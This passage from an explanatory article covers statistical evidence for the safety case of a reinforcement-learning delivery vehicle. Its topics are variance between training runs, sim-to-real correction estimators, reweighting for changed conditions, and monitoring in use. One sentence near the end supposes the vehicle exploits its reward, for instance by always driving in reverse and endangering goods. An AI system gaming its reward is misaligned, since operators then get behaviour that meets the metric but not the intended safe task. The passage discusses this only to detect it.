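
Testers can also use a formal model to calculate how well the best possible policy would do, and Gros and colleagues judge the network against that standard. About a third of the York missions ended with an empty battery. The trials don't show how many of those layouts it was possible to complete in 250 steps, but testers could calculate this from a sufficiently accurate formal model.

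## What the results say about the agent in use

Imrie and colleagues publish results for one trained policy, which succeeded in 602 of 1,000 trials in one simulator, with one rule for placing objects. These results can't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good policy, or whether a physical vehicle would do as well in a real yard.

### One policy or the algorithm

An operator who buys a finished vehicle needs to know that its frozen policy meets the requirement. A developer who expects to retrain every few months needs to know that the algorithm produces policies that meet it, which takes several training runs to test.

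Suppose the testers make m training runs and test each policy in n trials. Let σ_b² be the variance of the true success rate between training runs, and σ_w² the variance of a single trial's outcome for one policy. The observed rate for one run has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/n, because it depends on the policy that training happened to produce and on the layouts that the test happened to draw. Averaging over m independent runs divides this by m:

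$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}$$

Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average near 60%. Then σ_b² is 0.0025 and σ_w² is about 0.24. With three runs of 1,000 trials each, σ_b²/3 is about 0.00083 and σ_w²/3,000 is about 0.00008, so differences between runs account for about 91% of the variance.

| Training runs | Trials per run | Standard error of the average |
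|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 100 | 1.3 points |

Increasing the number of trials per run tenfold barely improves the estimate, while spreading the original 3,000 trials over 30 runs more than halves the error. An analyst who pooled the 3,000 outcomes and ignored which run each came from would report a standard error of only 0.9 points.

In practice, testers also have to estimate the spread from the runs. With three runs, a 95% interval that allows for this (using Student's t distribution) extends 4.3 standard errors each way, or about 13 points here, instead of 1.96 standard errors.

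If every new policy has to meet the requirement, a good average is not enough. If an algorithm's success rates are normally distributed with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 5 points, about one training run in six gives a policy below 60%. Counting the runs that pass is more direct. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots ten times with each method and counted the runs that reached a fixed success threshold. On a four-legged body called Ant, their method reached the threshold in all ten runs, a variant missing one component reached it in two, and five comparison methods reached it in none. Ten successes in ten runs give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 74% on the share of runs that succeed. Raising that bound to 95% would take 59 successful runs with no failures.

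Other recent papers give less information about differences between training runs. Tetteh and Fleming's main table gives averages over training runs without showing the spread. If three policies averaged 20, 20 and 200 over their worst tenth of trials, the table would show only 80, which isn't close to any of them. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which compares ways of encoding a robot's actions, computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling individual trials. This treats every trial as independent, so the intervals don't account for differences between training runs.

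### Retraining

The York developers would need new trials after retraining their vehicle, because retraining can alter every weight in the network and change the vehicle's behaviour in situations they did not mean to affect. For example, more practice beside the obstacle might teach the vehicle to take wide detours that drain its battery. With a spread of 5 points between training runs, the true success rates of two policies from the same algorithm would typically differ by five or six points, which is more than the margin of error of about three points from 1,000 trials.

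Results from earlier versions of an agent can still make the estimate for the newest version more precise. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained six versions of a driving policy on growing amounts of data. They had 1,000 evaluations of each of the five earlier versions but only 200 of the newest. They trained a neural network on the earlier versions' results to predict how a policy would do in a given scene, then adapted it to the newest version and corrected its predictions with that version's results.

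The variance of the estimate was 38.4% lower than with the 200 evaluations alone, about what 325 evaluations would give. Part of the reduction came from a test of the new policy that used fewer resources, whose results already had a correlation of about 0.83 with those of the more resource-intensive test. The more resource-intensive test was itself a simulation of driving on real roads.

Each correction comes from evaluations of the new policy that the network did not train on. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. Adding the old successes to the new ones can bias the estimate. If the old policy succeeded in 602 of 1,000 trials and the new one in 50 of 100, the pooled rate would be 59.3%, which mostly reflects a policy no longer in use.

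### From the simulator to the world

A physical vehicle's wheels slip, its sensors miss objects, and its motors respond late, so its success rate can differ from a simulated vehicle's. Imrie and colleagues write that Safety-Gymnasium can capture the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which is true by construction while the vehicle exists only in Safety-Gymnasium. The claim would no longer hold for the demonstrator they plan, in which a physical robot such as the Husky, a four-wheeled ground vehicle, would train in the Gazebo simulator before working in the real world.

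More simulated trials don't solve this problem, because they only narrow the interval around the simulator's own success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the simulator's rate with matched trials. The testers run the policy in N simulated trials and in n physical ones, and they also simulate each physical trial from the same starting arrangement. Let Yᵢ be the outcome of physical trial i, fᵢ the outcome of its simulated match, and f̃ⱼ the outcome of additional simulated trial j. The estimate is

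$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the simulator's success rate, and the second estimates how far that rate is from the real one. On average, the simulated outcomes cancel and leave the real success rate, however poor the simulator is. This requires both the matched and the additional trials to come from the mix of situations expected in use.

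Suppose a York vehicle succeeds in 62% of 10,000 simulated missions. The team also runs 100 physical missions and simulates the same 100 layouts:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical success | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Physical failure | 14 | 31 | 45 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The average difference between the physical and simulated results is 55% − 64% = −9 points, so the corrected estimate is 62% − 9 points = 53%. This is lower than the 55% from the physical missions alone because the agent did slightly better in simulation on these 100 layouts (64%) than on layouts in general (62%), which suggests that these 100 were easier than average.

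The differences have a variance of 0.19 − 0.09², or about 0.182, which gives the corrected estimate a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. With the physical missions alone, the standard error would be 5.0 points, and the team would need about 134 physical missions to reduce it to 4.3. Using the simulator reduces the number of physical missions needed by about a quarter.

How much the simulator improves the estimate depends on how well it predicts individual outcomes. If physical and simulated outcomes have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5, so with a correlation below 0.5, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the physical trials alone.

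Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this by multiplying the simulated outcomes by a factor that shrinks towards zero when the correlation is weak. With the best factor, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2\right)$$

The correlation in the York example is 0.62, which would give a standard error of 3.9 points, the same as from about 161 physical missions. The testers have to estimate the factor from the same small set of pairs, so the gain would be a little less certain.

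### Measured savings in real trials

| Study and test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues: robot arm, single-task policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues: robot arm, general policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Badithela and colleagues: same general policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |
| *Sim2Val*: car, closest distance to another vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | 83% (138 instead of 807) |
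| *Sim2Val*: four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 0.07 | Almost none |

Badithela and colleagues tested policies that had learned from human demonstrations to pick up objects and put them down. Each comparison used 60 real tests matched with simulated ones, plus hundreds or thousands of additional simulated tests. The team calculated how many real tests alone would give an equally narrow 90% interval. Dropping one difficult starting position from the general policy's tests removed the benefit of adding simulated tests. The policy did well from the other three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

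The extra simulated objects in these tests came from online libraries, while the real ones were about 120 items, mostly toy kitchen objects. The team removed library objects with no real counterpart in category or shape, but the two sets still only roughly come from the same distribution, which weakens the guarantee behind the intervals.

In the car tests, the simulator reconstructed recorded drives by the same policy, which probably explains the very high correlation. The four-legged robot is more similar to the York vehicle because its policy was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. With 200 matched tests and 400 additional simulated ones, the variance fell by only 0.3%.

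Luo, Yang and colleagues then used 50 of the robot's pairs to learn a better prediction from the simulated result and the speed command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching the improved precision without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that comparison seems to leave out those 50 pairs. By their formula, 145 pairs would match 200 real tests, or 195 pairs including the 50 used for learning. The printed variances differ by about 6%.

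The methods also differ in how reliable their intervals are. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for any number of trials if the sampling assumptions hold. They note that the *Sim2Val* intervals rely on an estimated variance, which can be too small when there are few pairs. In their experiment, which used one simulator as a stand-in for reality, the coverage of the *Sim2Val* intervals fell as they added simulated data.

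The method in Chen and Weng's *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) doesn't need matched trials. It extends the gambler's bets used in sequential testing by using a collection of simulators to choose each bet on the next physical outcome, with more weight given to simulators that have predicted well so far. Only physical outcomes change the gambler's wealth, so a poor simulator widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it, and testers can stop at any time. The intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, but only about 10% narrower with ten or fewer trials. The nine did not include Badithela and colleagues' method, and the percentages measure interval width, not the number of trials saved.

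Testers should check the correlation between simulated and real results trial by trial, because averaging can make it look stronger. *DreamFAR* (2026) compares a learned simulator with a real robot on household tasks, with 32 trials in each for every policy and task. The average progress scores have a correlation of 0.71, but there are only six pairs of averages, so a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. The simulator also tended to show more progress than the robot made.

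A small number of physical trials cannot rule out a rare harm, whatever correction is applied. Suppose the simulated York vehicle never collides, and 100 matched physical missions also pass without a collision. By the rule of three, the physical vehicle could still collide in up to 3% of missions, which is the same limit the physical missions would give without a simulator.

### When operating conditions change

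Even a perfect simulator gives a rate only for the mix of situations in the trials. If the mix changes but the situations themselves do not, testers can often recompute the rate from their records, without new trials. Suppose the York team sorted its 1,000 internal trials by the distance to the goal at the start and found the following (the breakdown is invented, but the total matches the published one):

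| Distance to goal | Trials | Successes | Success rate | Share of missions in a larger yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 400 | 320 | 80% | 20% |
| Medium | 350 | 200 | 57% | 30% |
| Long | 250 | 82 | 33% | 50% |

Weighting each success rate by its share in the larger yard gives an overall success rate of 49.5%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the same policy would clearly breach SR1 there.

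This calculation assumes that a long trip in the new yard is as difficult as a long trip in the trials. It fails if long trips there also pass through narrower gaps, and it can't correct for worn tyres, which could lower the success rate at every distance. It also works only if the log includes whatever changed, so a team that didn't record the lighting can't reweight its trials for a darker building.

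For situations that never occurred in the trials, no recomputation is possible. The results then give only limits. If 10% of missions involve a second moving vehicle and the observed rate of 60.2% holds for the rest, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 54.2% to 64.2%. Whether this matters depends on the requirement. The general verification trials put an upper bound of 7.4% on the collision rate. If every mission in an untested situation ended in a collision, SR3 would still hold as long as such missions made up no more than 2.8% of the total:

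$$0.972\times 7.4\%+0.028\times 100\%\approx 10\%$$

Results from the old conditions can support new trials but not replace them. *X4Val* also evaluated a policy trained on American roads for use in Germany. American results helped train the predictor, but the final estimate used only German scenes. The team tested the policy in some of these scenes, but not in the larger set of 86,848. The American data helped reduce the variance by 15% to 20% compared with using the German evaluations alone. The team measured the distance between the planned position after three seconds and the recorded one, which is not a direct measure of safety.

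### The stages of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AMLAS-RL produces the part of the case about the reinforcement learning component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a section of the argument linking that evidence to a safety claim.

| Stage | Evidence it leaves | York example |
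|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the component | SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that developers can work with | The same three, because the policy has full control of the vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements with a justification; plans for training, internal tests and verification | Random layouts, plus targeted starts in the verification plan |
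| 4. Model learning | Development log, policy and internal test results | A DDPG policy and 1,000 internal trials |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results and log | General and targeted trials, and a model check |
| 6. Model deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | Described, but the policy did not qualify |

AMLAS-RL differs most from the original AMLAS in Stage 3, where AMLAS requires datasets. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data, so AMLAS-RL requires plans instead and applies the data requirements to the simulator. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics accurately, cover the operating environment, and give the agent inputs like those it will receive in use. The training plan must make the agent explore and return to situations where it needs practice.

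After the targeted trials, Imrie and colleagues advised returning to Stage 3 to reconsider all three plans. That could help with the starts near the obstacle, but trials could never confirm SR2 because it would still allow no exceptions. To change SR2, the team would have to go back to Stage 1, where it set the requirement.

Stage 6 tests the policy inside the complete system. For the York vehicle, the team would use scenarios that cover the whole delivery, including the tasks before and after the drive, and would check the condition of the goods. A paired correction would fit here, because the team would first have physical trials at this stage. If the vehicle fails, the developers may return to Stage 4 and add a shield, a program that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one.

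Once a vehicle has a shield, the trials have to test the policy and the shield together, because the vehicle's behaviour depends on both. The shield can also fail. In tests by Daneshmand and colleagues, a separate controller took over whenever the simulated robot left a safe region, but in the Ant environment, 8.7% of these interventions still ended in a fall.

Imrie and colleagues contrast their procedure with a 2024 safety case for the Quanser QCar, a small self-driving car for laboratories. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues wrote that case for an existing reinforcement learning component and, according to Imrie and colleagues, applied only three of the AMLAS stages. The QCar case has the advantage of a physical vehicle, which the York example lacks. But a team that starts from a finished component has less opportunity to change the requirements or the training plan if the evidence is weak.

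### Evidence and records in use

Bragg and Habli made a more basic objection in *What Is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018). As Imrie and colleagues summarise it, traditional assurance relies on deterministic behaviour and is inadequate for systems that adapt. Bragg and Habli's alternative includes continuous monitoring, safe ways to reconfigure the system and fall back on a safe mode, and a safety argument that changes with the system.

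The objection is strongest for an agent that keeps learning in use, because each update produces a new policy that no earlier trial tested. The operator could collect updates, test each candidate as a frozen policy and install it only if it passes, but the agent would then adapt more slowly. Even a frozen policy needs monitoring, because its surroundings can change.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) turns such concerns into 17 questions that developers must answer with evidence. Three developers applied the questions to their own projects. One question is how the system detects situations outside its training. A developer of drones that avoid obstacles answered that the system measures how far each observation lies from the training data, allowing for how much each sensor reading normally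 varies. Another drone developer had no complete answer. These results show that the questions can expose gaps, but not that answering them makes a system safer.

AMLAS-RL's log of erroneous behaviour must record sequences of states, because the decision that made a crash unavoidable may come many steps earlier. Imrie and colleagues would record what the York vehicle did whenever it crashed or entered an unsafe zone, and look for signs that it had exploited the reward. For example, a vehicle might learn to always drive in reverse, which could endanger the goods, depending on how it carries them.

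The operator can't calculate a failure rate from a log of failures alone, so they should also count all missions to check whether the vehicle still meets its requirements, and record the starting layouts to check whether the mix still resembles the one in the trials. If the York vehicle had 40 collisions in its first 500 missions, compared with 27 in the 500 general verification trials, chance could still explain the difference. But the upper bound on the collision rate in use would be just over 10%, so those missions alone would not support SR3.

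The operator will look at these counts many times, so the alarm should use a confidence sequence or another method that allows for repeated checks. The operator should also decide before deployment which result will take the vehicle out of service, since the pressure to keep it running will be greater once deliveries depend on it.
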